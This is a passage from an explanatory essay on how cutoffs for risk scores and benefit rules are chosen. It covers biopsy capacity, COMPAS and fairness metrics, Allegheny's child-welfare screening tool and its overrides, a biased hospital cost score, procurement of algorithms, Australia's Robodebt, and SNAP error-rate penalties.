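The number of staff or beds often determines the cutoff. If the health service can carry out only 200 biopsies, it will presumably offer them to the 100 people at 40 percent risk and then to 100 of the 300 people at 15 percent. The cutoff is then 15 percent, and the service finds 55 cases.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that fixing how many people to act on is equivalent to fixing a cost, provided that risks are spread smoothly across the population. The risk of the last person selected determines that cost. In the example that risk is 15 percent, so a manager who pays for 200 biopsies has in effect chosen a cost ratio of 5.7, even if she thought only about her budget. If more people were at high risk next year, the same 200 biopsies would raise the cutoff even if nobody's view of the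 disease had changed.

| Method | Cutoff | Biopsies | Cases missed | False alarms | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention of 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 115 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 score | 18.6% | 100 | 75 | 60 | 4.4 |
| Capacity of 200 | 15% | 200 | 60 | 145 | 5.7 |
| Youden's index | 11.5% | 400 | 30 | 315 | 7.7 |

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a cutoff after a model has been trained. Their program calculates the cutoff that best fits a set of weights for missed cases, false alarms and differences between groups, and the cutoff that would use up the available capacity, then adopts the higher of the two. They tried this on records about income, reoffending and hospital patients, and capacity determined the cutoff in 80.8 percent of 9,000 tests. They conclude that capacity limits dominate ethical priorities.

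That percentage depends heavily on the settings they tested. Capacity determined only 32 percent of cutoffs when missed cases had a low weight, but all of them when the weight was high. It determined 98.7 percent of cutoffs when the system could act on a tenth of the people, but only 42.1 percent when it could act on four tenths.

The weights are also harder to interpret than they look, because they apply to error rates, as in Youden's index, rather than to individual errors. In the biopsy example, giving the rate of missed cases twice the weight of the rate of false alarms would imply that one missed case is as bad as about 15 false alarms.

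Still, in the tests, raising capacity from 10 to 30 percent of the people roughly doubled the average share of cases found, from 25.5 to 52.5 percent. But capacity is also a choice, because someone decided how many nurses to hire. When capacity limits how many people can get help, much of the value judgment is in the budget, and the people who set it may never have seen a risk score.

### Can the people who predict leave the decision to others?

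Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner also quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5 percent.

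Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier steps in research, such as classifying ambiguous evidence.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This is attractive because one probability can serve many decisions. A 15 percent risk might justify a phone call but not a biopsy, so the number would be more useful to a patient's doctor than the label "high risk" alone.

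Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a 15 percent risk has accepted the hypothesis that the risk is 15 percent, which needs a value judgment of its own. That seems right, but it probably doesn't weaken the reply much, because she can give a margin of error, and settling on an estimate commits her to much less than ordering a biopsy would.

Dominitz and Manski show when Jeffrey's division of labour works. If the prediction model is correct and has enough data, a researcher can supply the probabilities and let someone else choose the cutoff without making decisions worse, whatever that person's values are. If the model is wrong, separating the two tasks can lead to worse decisions, because a modeller who doesn't know the cutoff can't know where accuracy matters most. With a cutoff of 20 percent, an error that moves a patient's estimated risk from 30 to 35 percent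 doesn't affect the decision about her, but one that moves it from 18 to 23 percent does.

Developers also make value judgments before their software produces any probability. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that designing software to predict reoffending involves trade-offs that reflect values. One such choice is what to predict. Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested him again. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, a model trained on arrests will exaggerate how likely the people who live there are to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some developers predict arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe those arrests are less prone to this bias. Someone then has to decide whether a more reliable measure is worth the narrower outcome.

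Publishing a score without a cutoff meets much of Rudner's point. It lets a doctor or a judge decide for herself how to weigh false positives against false negatives, and she can answer for that choice in a way that a software developer usually can't. But she has to realise that the choice is hers. Labels such as "low" and "high" undo much of the benefit, because the labels themselves need cutoffs.

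### Why one cutoff gives groups different error rates

Suppose that the 1,000 people are 500 women and 500 men, and that the disease is more common in men.

| | At 5% risk | At 15% risk | At 40% risk | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 460 |
| Men | 200 | 220 | 80 | 75 | 425 |

With a 20 percent cutoff, everyone who gets a biopsy has the same 40 percent chance of being ill. Yet 48 of the 425 healthy men (11 percent) have a needless biopsy, compared with 12 of the 460 healthy women (less than 3 percent). Men have a higher false positive rate because more of them, including more of the healthy ones, are above the cutoff. However, the service misses more of the ill women (80 percent) than of the ill men (57 percent).

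The service could equalise the false positive rates by offering biopsies to 47 of the 80 women at 15 percent risk and to none of the 220 men at the same risk. In effect, women would have a lower cutoff than men. When two groups have different patterns of risk, equalising their error rates generally requires different cutoffs. Singh and colleagues avoid this remedy because American law forbids separate cutoffs by race or sex in areas such as employment.

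The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that some American judges use when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. The news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and treated 5 or more as high risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) recounts ProPublica's finding that 44.9 percent of black defendants who were not rearrested had a high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants who were not rearrested. But black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Among defendants who scored 7, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 61 percent of black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2016) used the same records to argue that a score can be free of predictive bias and still harm one group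 more, depending on how and where people use it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk score from these records and simulated a court that detains the riskiest 30 percent of defendants. With a single cutoff, the court would have detained 32 percent of the black defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime in the next two years, compared with 14 percent of the white ones. Separate cutoffs for each group could equalise these rates, but the researchers estimated that released defendants would then commit 7 percent more violent crime and that 14 percent of those detained would have risks below the single cutoff. The estimates rely on arrests, so biased policing could account for some of the apparent difference in risk.

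Long argues that unequal false positive rates aren't unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who marks two classes by the same standard, and whose B grades are right 80 percent of the time in both. One class has 20 students who deserve an A and 10 who deserve a B, and the other has the reverse. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A students in the first class, or 10 percent, and to 4 of the 10 in the second, or 40 percent. Filbert, one of those four, has good reason to complain about his grade. But he has no reason to wish he had been in the other class, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there. Long concludes that if nobody has reason to prefer the other group, the difference in rates alone can't make the procedure unfair.

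He also points out that equalising the rates can hurt the people it is supposed to help. If a city gave cash to people at high risk of arrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for black residents, and fewer of them would get the money.

Long's argument is strongest when the score doesn't depend on group membership. Filbert's paper is the same in either class, but if a score uses sex, a man may be rated a higher risk than a woman with the same record, which gives him reason to wish he were in the other group. Leaving sex out can be unfair too. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who treated a woman's 7 like a man's 7 would be too harsh on the woman.

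Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. When a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further wrongful detention may do more damage, which would justify a higher cutoff for that community. This argument for separate cutoffs depends on how much harm the mistakes do, as the cutoff in the formula does.

A calibrated score and a single cutoff don't guarantee fairness either. Suppose the health service ignored everything it knew about each woman and gave all 500 women their average risk of 8 percent. The score would still be calibrated, since 8 percent of the women are ill. But no woman would reach either cutoff, and the 20 women at 40 percent risk would go without a biopsy. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, in which American banks refused loans to creditworthy people because of their neighbourhoods.

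### Where the formula stops working

The harm from a needless biopsy or a missed case can differ between patients, although the formula has so far used the same values for everyone. A biopsy may be far more dangerous for a frail patient, and early treatment may do little for someone who is already dying of something else. The formula can account for such differences only if different patients have different cutoffs. American guidelines on bowel cancer screening partly do this. They recommend screening less readily after 75, and past 85 the harms are expected to outweigh any benefit. Dominitz and Manski find it curious that the 1.7 percent cutoff for breast cancer doesn't vary with age or other illnesses.

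They also show how badly a single cutoff can perform when the downsides of treatment vary between patients. They judge a rule by its maximum regret, which is how far it could fall short of the best decision in the worst case. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients, one that should be treated above a 10 percent risk and the other only above 90 percent. On a scale where 1 is the gap between being healthy and having the disease untreated, a single cutoff of 50 percent has a maximum regret of 0.4, even if every predicted risk is correct. A doctor who ignored the predictions and treated everyone in the first group and nobody in the second would have a maximum regret of 0.1.

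Wrong probabilities cause a different problem. If the software reports only half of each person's true risk, a service that sets a 20 percent cutoff is starting at a true risk of 40 percent, and its cost ratio is 1.5, not the 4 it believes it has chosen. Correcting the score would solve this but isn't always possible, so Dominitz and Manski also ask whether a different cutoff can compensate.

One set of calculations used four types of patient and costs that would make 50 percent the right cutoff if the predictions were correct. When a straight line was fitted to risks that could follow any pattern, maximum regret was 0.34 at a 50 percent cutoff and 0.30 at 30 or 70 percent, so moving the cutoff away from 50 percent helped, but only modestly. Assuming that risk never fell from one type of patient to the next helped far more, cutting maximum regret to 0.08. These are worst cases, and ordinary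 errors may do much less harm.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also note that a cautious decision-maker may accept a worse average result to avoid a small chance of disaster. They add that the value of acting on one person can depend on what happens to others. If the disease were infectious, for example, finding one case early could prevent several more.

Rights are harder to include in a cost ratio. Nobody thinks a health service may force a biopsy on a patient because her risk is 40 percent, or because the total for all 1,000 people comes out better that way. She can refuse, so the cutoff determines only whether she is offered the biopsy, whereas a defendant can't refuse detention. Long argues that jailing someone needlessly arguably violates his rights as well as harming him, and many philosophers object to treating such violations as one more harm to add up. Someone who holds that view could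 still name a cutoff, perhaps a very high one, and anyone could work out the cost ratio it implies, but she would have chosen the cutoff on other grounds. Someone who thinks it is wrong to jail people for crimes they haven't yet committed would reject every cutoff for detention, however accurate the score.

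## Who has chosen the cutoffs on risk scores, and do overrides help?

Public bodies have had to set numeric cutoffs, even though some people would reject any cutoff for detention. In the First Step Act of 2018, the US Congress told the Justice Department to sort federal prisoners into four bands by their risk of reoffending (minimum, low, medium and high). It left the department to choose the scores that divide the bands.

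Researchers working for the department built a points scale called PATTERN, with separate versions for men and women, and the department published it in July 2019. The cutoff between the low and medium risk bands matters most to prisoners. Most prisoners can earn credits by completing courses and other programmes, but generally only those in the minimum and low bands can use the credits to leave prison early. A prisoner in a higher band needs the warden to approve an exception, which is a form of override.

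In December 2021 a review for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. Scoring mistakes had also put thousands of people in the wrong risk band. In 2022 the department adopted version 1.3 and redrew the bands, expecting more Black and Hispanic prisoners to fall into the two lowest. It was still using that version in 2025.

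Moving the bands made some prisoners eligible for earlier release without changing how dangerous they were. The prediction errors were a good reason to change something, but a more lenient cutoff for everyone makes more people from every group eligible and doesn't correct a score that is too high for one group. How many more people should be eligible depends on how bad a new crime is compared with months of needless imprisonment, a question that could not be settled in the review.

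### The Allegheny protocol

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. The county has discretion over the rest, which made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports it received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

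Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on records of child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental-health treatment. It estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The first version also estimated the chance of another report. The county converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and each number covers five percent of the child records that the developers used. A score of 20 therefore puts a child in the top five percent for estimated risk, but fewer than half of the children with that score are removed.

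Staff see one result for the whole household, based on the highest-scoring child. The software defaults to an investigation if the result is above one cutoff and to closing the report if it is below another. Supervisors can override either default.

| Date | Investigate by default | Close by default |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Removal score of 18 or more | No such rule |
| April 2019 | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger | 10 or less, with every child at least 12 |
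| April 2024 | 18 or more, with a child under 16 | 12 or less, with every child at least 7 |

In the 2019 version of the Allegheny tool, 24 percent of reports fell under the "high-risk protocol" and 4 percent under the low-risk one, and screeners had full discretion over the other 72 percent (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The written definition of high risk included 16-year-olds, but the message on the screener's computer read "under age 16", so a household whose only child was 16 met the written definition but not the on-screen one.

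The low-risk cutoffs have since changed substantially. In 2019, a report about an eight-year-old with a score of 12 came with no recommendation; by 2024, the software's default was to close such a report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) attributes such changes to the county's leadership, with input from front-line staff and data analysis. This account doesn't explain how those involved weighed the harm of a needless investigation against the risk of leaving a child unvisited.

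Scoring each household by its riskiest child also has large effects. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of the child records, but 24 percent of reports came under the high-risk protocol. If each child independently had a 15 percent chance of scoring that high, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of crossing the cutoff, compared with 15 percent for a family with one. The real difference is probably smaller because siblings share much of their history, but the rule still makes larger families more likely to cross the cutoff.

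*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a report about a five-year-old who scores 5. Her ten-year-old sibling scores 10 and her fifteen-year-old brother scores 18. The brother's score puts the family under the high-risk protocol, although the report isn't about him. The auditors applied this protocol to the county's records from 2010 to 2014 and found that 33 percent of Black households would have been high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Family size didn't explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

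The auditors then rebuilt the model without juvenile probation records. A common measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high risk fell by more than 10 percent. If two models are about equally accurate, accuracy can't be the reason for choosing the one that flags more families with a particular history. The auditors also found pairs of people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of mental-health or addiction treatment. That record added up to three points, enough to move a family from 15 to 18.

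The county's defence starts with what its staff did before they had a score. They investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, only one percent of which led to a removal within two years. They also closed one in four of the highest-risk cases, and nine in ten of the children in those closed cases were reported again within two years. Someone who objects to the cutoff at 18 therefore has to compare it with those decisions, not with a perfect screener.

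The county also argues that the tool has narrowed racial gaps. It cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises an evaluation by Stanford researchers the county hired. They estimated that the tool and the policies around it closed 32 percent of the racial gap in investigations and all of the gap in removals within six months, but neither estimate was statistically significant.

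The tool's effect is hard to separate from other changes, because the period after its introduction included the start of the covid pandemic and the county altered other policies too. The share of investigated children whose families then got services fell by 20 percent, but it also fell by 18.4 percent in abuse cases, where the tool played no part. An earlier Stanford evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that accuracy "may have slightly decreased" on one measure.

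The ACLU and the county can both be right about race, because they made different comparisons. The ACLU counted which households would get the label, while the county compared its staff's decisions before and after they had the tool. Cheng and colleagues, whom the ACLU's audit also cites, found that the screeners' decisions produced a smaller racial gap than always following the tool would have. So the tool may have improved on the old system partly because people didn't always follow it.

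Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to its Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Investigators who visit a family never see its score, which limits how much a high score can influence later decisions.

### A cutoff on the wrong quantity

A hospital's choice of what to predict can matter more than its cutoff. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a score that a large American hospital used to find patients for a care-management programme, which gave people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The higher cutoff works like a capacity limit because the score determines which patients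 are in the top 3%, but that share stays the same however ill the patients are overall.

This score predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting treatment, so the score understated how ill they were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The score predicted costs quite accurately, so testing that accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

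The researchers ran two experiments, both with the cutoff at the 97th percentile. In the first, they simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. In the second, they trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those above the cutoff when the model predicted total costs and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the score, since no model predicts illness perfectly.

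Doctors helped decide who enrolled, so they had a chance to correct the list, but they undid only a small part of the bias. A model trained to predict illness would have undone much more.

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a prototype that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. That test doesn't show which score any particular hospital uses today.

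### Buying a policy

The hospital had bought a prediction of costs and used it as a measure of need. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that government agencies often give away important choices in the same way. An agency buys software much as it buys other goods, by describing a function and inviting bids. The vendor then makes choices that the agency may not know exist: what to predict, which records to use, how to trade false positives against false negatives, and how certain the system must be before it flags someone.

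American law makes cutoffs set through contracts easy to overlook. Contracts are exempt from the public comment process that CMS followed when it lowered its network cutoff to 85 percent. Generally only competitors who lost the bid can challenge a contract, so a prisoner or a parent affected by the cutoff has no standing to do so.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is the COMPAS risk score in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis took his challenge to its use in his sentencing to the state's highest court, but the courts never established how the score took account of sex. The state said the score compared each offender with others of the same sex. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that officials had deliberated about this before buying the software, and concluded that the officials had left the decision to the vendor.

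Agencies have some reasons for working this way. Many lack staff who could design such a system or judge somebody else's design, and vendors often refuse to disclose how their products work. The US Internal Revenue Service has described its use of predictive models as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback. Some cities have refused to release details because people might use them to evade detection. That worry is reasonable for a cutoff that triggers a tax audit, but much less so for a child-welfare score that depends on old jail records, which a parent can't change.

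Allegheny County has shown that a government can buy software without keeping it secret. Law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six kinds of algorithm. Allegheny was the only jurisdiction that supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. It had chosen a university team from 15 bidders, commissioned an ethical review and held six community meetings. The first version cost $1,185,424, about a third of which paid for two outside evaluations.

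The county also wrote the high-risk protocol into its own policy, so residents know it is responsible for the cutoff of 18. But its contractors made many smaller choices. The developers described one of these, the cutoff for including variables in the model, as "rather arbitrary" and the product of trial and error. The ACLU could criticise that choice because the developers had published it, but for most purchased scores critics would have no such account to read.

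Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policy decisions, explain them publicly and consult outside experts. They also want agencies to buy systems that show users where the value judgments are. This would take time and money, and a small agency might reasonably skip it for software that sorts mail. The case for doing it is much stronger when a cutoff determines who is released from prison.

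### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

Officials often respond to criticism of a cutoff by saying that a person makes the final decision. A fault in the first version of Allegheny's risk-scoring software gave researchers a rare chance to test whether that safeguard works. The software miscalculated some facts about families, often recording a zero instead of the correct value, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low.

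*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to staff with the scores the model should have produced. It covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, starting 19 months before the tool was introduced. Staff investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because they were already investigating as many as they could, but they chose different reports afterwards. Among reports that should have scored above the cutoff of 18, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

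The screeners did not always follow the displayed score. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others they investigated, so the screeners seem to have identified families with real problems. Reports whose true score was above the cutoff were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

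Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear correction only among the highest scores. When the software wrongly labeled an investigation mandatory, screeners investigated 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for all reports with that label. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, and some of the errors were small, but the mistaken label probably led to investigations of some families who would otherwise have been left alone.

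This is encouraging evidence about one kind of error. The screeners could hear the call and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff hired later might do worse because they would have less practice judging cases without a score. The study also doesn't show whether people would notice a problem like the hospital's, where the data were correct but the score predicted the wrong thing.

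### Judges and risk bands

Overrides have had different results in some courts. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants in the low and moderate bands. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) compares bail decisions before and after the change. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew, both because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

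A score can also influence judges through its bands alone. Cowgill (2018), in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, studied defendants in Broward County whose COMPAS scores fell just on either side of a cutoff between bands. This method, regression discontinuity, treats people near a cutoff as almost identical, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the cutoff. Defendants just above it spent longer in jail before trial than those just below, even though judges were free to ignore the bands.

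In Maryland, clerical errors sometimes gave judges the wrong sentencing recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research which found that judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Allegheny's screeners did roughly the opposite, since they were better at catching scores that were too low. A screener may worry most about closing a report on a child who is then hurt, while a judge may worry more about a sentence that is too harsh. If so, an override both corrects mistakes and replaces the cutoff's implied view of which mistake is worse with one person's view.

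### Why the findings differ

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is much more critical of human oversight. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms, including some about the Allegheny tool. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green compared the oversight these policies call for with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that most of the research suggests people can't reliably provide it. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by letting agencies adopt bad software and then blame the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

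Staff in Allegheny caught many errors, which suggests that overrides can work under some conditions. But one office's experience doesn't refute Green's conclusion, which is about whether a government can rely on overrides as a general safeguard.

Whether an override helps probably depends most on what the person knows. A screener who has just heard a teacher describe a child's injuries has information that the model lacks. A judge with a few minutes and a short file may have little to add except a general impression of the defendant, which prejudice can easily influence. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues recently found child-welfare staff reasoning in a similar way.

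*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to a family's past and missed the context. They rarely changed a decision to match a score, though they did not object to algorithms in principle. The study was observational, so it can't establish whether the children would have been better off if the caseworkers had relied more on the scores.

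A randomised trial in Larimer County, also in Colorado, gives stronger evidence that a score and a person can do better together. According to Allegheny County's summary, access to a similar tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 50 percent and the gap in children's hospital visits for injuries by 56 percent. However, the trial tested whether staff should have a score, so it doesn't show whether their overrides improved on it.

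Time pressure and complicated tasks also lead people to rely too much on software, according to studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. A typical report in Allegheny takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, which leaves time to look things up. Even so, some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. An official with two minutes per case would presumably disagree less often, even if the law allowed her to.

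Agencies can also make overrides more useful by recording them. Since the 2019 version, Allegheny has required supervisors who close a high-risk report to explain why in writing. This discourages careless overrides but also justified ones, because following the default needs no explanation. An agency could reduce that imbalance by asking staff for a short reason in a sample of the cases where they followed the default.

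The records are useful mainly for judging the cutoff. In the tool's first 17 months, staff closed about a third of the reports that the software had marked for mandatory investigation. The cutoff was probably too low if those families rarely came to the county's attention again, and the staff were probably too confident if they often did. If supervisors closed reports about white families more readily than similar reports about Black families, the county would have the same problem as Kentucky. Without records, an agency can't tell which of these happened. An agency that forbids overrides, as Australia has done with software that assesses older people for home care, can't learn from them either.

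### Who loses when help is scarce

When places are limited, an override for one person usually affects someone else. If Allegheny can investigate only 45 percent of reports, a screener who adds one family has to leave out another, though she may never know which. The same is true of a doctor who finds a place for her own patient in a care programme.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out who gains and loses under two ways of sharing scarce help. A strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, which creates a cutoff wherever the help runs out. A weighted system gives every category a fixed share.

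They illustrate this with the number of people in a large North American city's homeless shelters in October 2024. Suppose the city has 468 homes, enough for five percent of those people, and puts families ahead of single adults. Even though the city never considers refugee status, refugee claimants then have a 5.5 percent chance of a home and everyone else has a 4.4 percent chance, because refugee claimants are more likely to be in families.

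An official might consider a gap of about one percentage point trivial, while someone waiting for a home might notice that refugee claimants are 26 percent more likely to get one. Both descriptions are correct, but as budgets change, the gap in percentage points can stay the same while the relative likelihood changes. If one group's chance of getting help rises from 40 to 41 percent and another's from 1 to 2 percent, the gap is still 39 points, but the first group goes from 40 times as likely to get help to about 20 times as likely.

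Reserving 70 percent of the homes for families and 30 percent for single adults would cut the relative advantage from 26 to 13 percent, but it would also take about 140 of the 468 homes away from families. Moon and Guha chose those weights arbitrarily, and their model doesn't measure how much a home would help each person. If living in a shelter harms children much more than adults, the strict ranking may be the better policy despite the wider gap. A caseworker who overrides it for one desperate single adult may also be right, but with only 468 homes, a family will wait longer.

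## What has happened when software decided who gets a benefit?

Allegheny's supervisors can override the cutoff of 18 because the county chose that number and lets them depart from it. Many benefit rules don't give officials that discretion. The law sets an income limit, and the software only has to compare a claimant's income with it. The result can be badly wrong if the software uses a different income from the one the law specifies, even though this looks like the safest job to give a computer because nobody has to weigh competing interests and the arithmetic is almost always right.

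### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to find people it thought it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The income test behind it was lawful. People on unemployment benefit could earn a small amount each fortnight, and above that their payment shrank as their earnings rose. To apply the test, officials needed to know what each person had earned each fortnight.

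The tax office's records showed only how much an employer had paid someone over a year, or over the part of the year the job lasted. Officials who saw a mismatch used to ask the employer for payroll records. Unless the person supplied better evidence, the new software divided the total evenly across the fortnights and applied the income test to the average.

In an example with invented figures, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $150. A woman earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. She reports her earnings correctly and owes nothing. The software averages her yearly pay of $16,900 across 26 fortnights, which gives $650. Someone earning $650 a fortnight should get $250 rather than $500, so the software calculates a debt of 13 × $250, or $3,250.

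The only error in that calculation is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady part-time job. But the government used it on people claiming unemployment benefit, whom it suited least because they had often just lost a job or were about to start one.

Averaging can be fair. The British carer who earned £150 one week and £250 the next would have kept her allowance if officials had averaged her pay. British regulations allowed that, but the Australian income test applied to each fortnight separately. Australian government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation.

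The government raised at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars in debts against more than 400,000 people before conceding in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. To contest a debt, people had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. The software had shifted much of the work of establishing what people earned to those who received the letters.

Software can also keep applying a limit after the law has changed. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* summarises an investigation into automated cancellations of Australian job seekers' payments. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that some cancellations were unlawful because the system had not been updated to reflect a change in the law. A colleague might soon correct an official who missed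 an amendment, but a program applies the old rule in every case until somebody rewrites it.

### SNAP's income tests and error bands

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Federal law sets two main income tests. A household's gross income must usually be no more than 130 percent of the poverty line, and its net income must be no more than 100 percent after deductions for costs such as housing and childcare. Households with an elderly or disabled member face only the net test. States can raise the gross limit as high as 200 percent, and California has done so. Within these limits, the benefit falls gradually, by about 30 cents for each extra dollar of net income, but a household can still lose its remaining benefit all at once if a small raise takes it over the gross limit.

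Caseworkers turn payslips, rents and family circumstances into those figures and sometimes make mistakes. State auditors check a random sample of households that receive benefits. The US Department of Agriculture then estimates each state's payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a percentage of all benefits issued.

The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves, but a 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, will make states with high error rates pay part of the cost from October 2027.

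| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Annual bill for a state that issues $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $200 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $400 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $600 million |

These bands are bumpy in Kolber's sense. In a state that issues $4 billion a year, a hundredth of a percentage point is $400,000 of mistaken payments. A rise from 5.99 to 6 percent would cost that state $200 million, but a further rise to 7.99 percent would add nothing. The rate is also estimated from a sample, so chance could put a state near a cutoff on either side of it.

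The law makes an odd exception for states whose rate was about 13.3 percent or higher in fiscal 2025 or 2026, giving them one or two extra years before they have to pay. This gives the states with the most to fix more time, but it also means that a state at 13.5 percent may briefly be better off than one at 9 percent.

For the first year's bill, which starts in October 2027, states can choose their error rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026. Each later bill uses the rate from three years before. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so a state that improves its checks now would not affect its bill until October 2029.

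A Senate committee's farm bill would delay the start of the scheme, according to an October 2026 Congressional Research Service report cited in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). Chohlas-Wood also notes that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP to avoid the cost.

A state's error rate also depends on what the government counts. In fiscal 2024, a payment had to be wrong by more than $56 to count as an error. Auditors sample only households that receive benefits, so wrongly turning a family away doesn't raise the rate. A state could in principle get below 6 percent by demanding so many documents that people with complicated incomes gave up.

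### Choosing which cases to recheck

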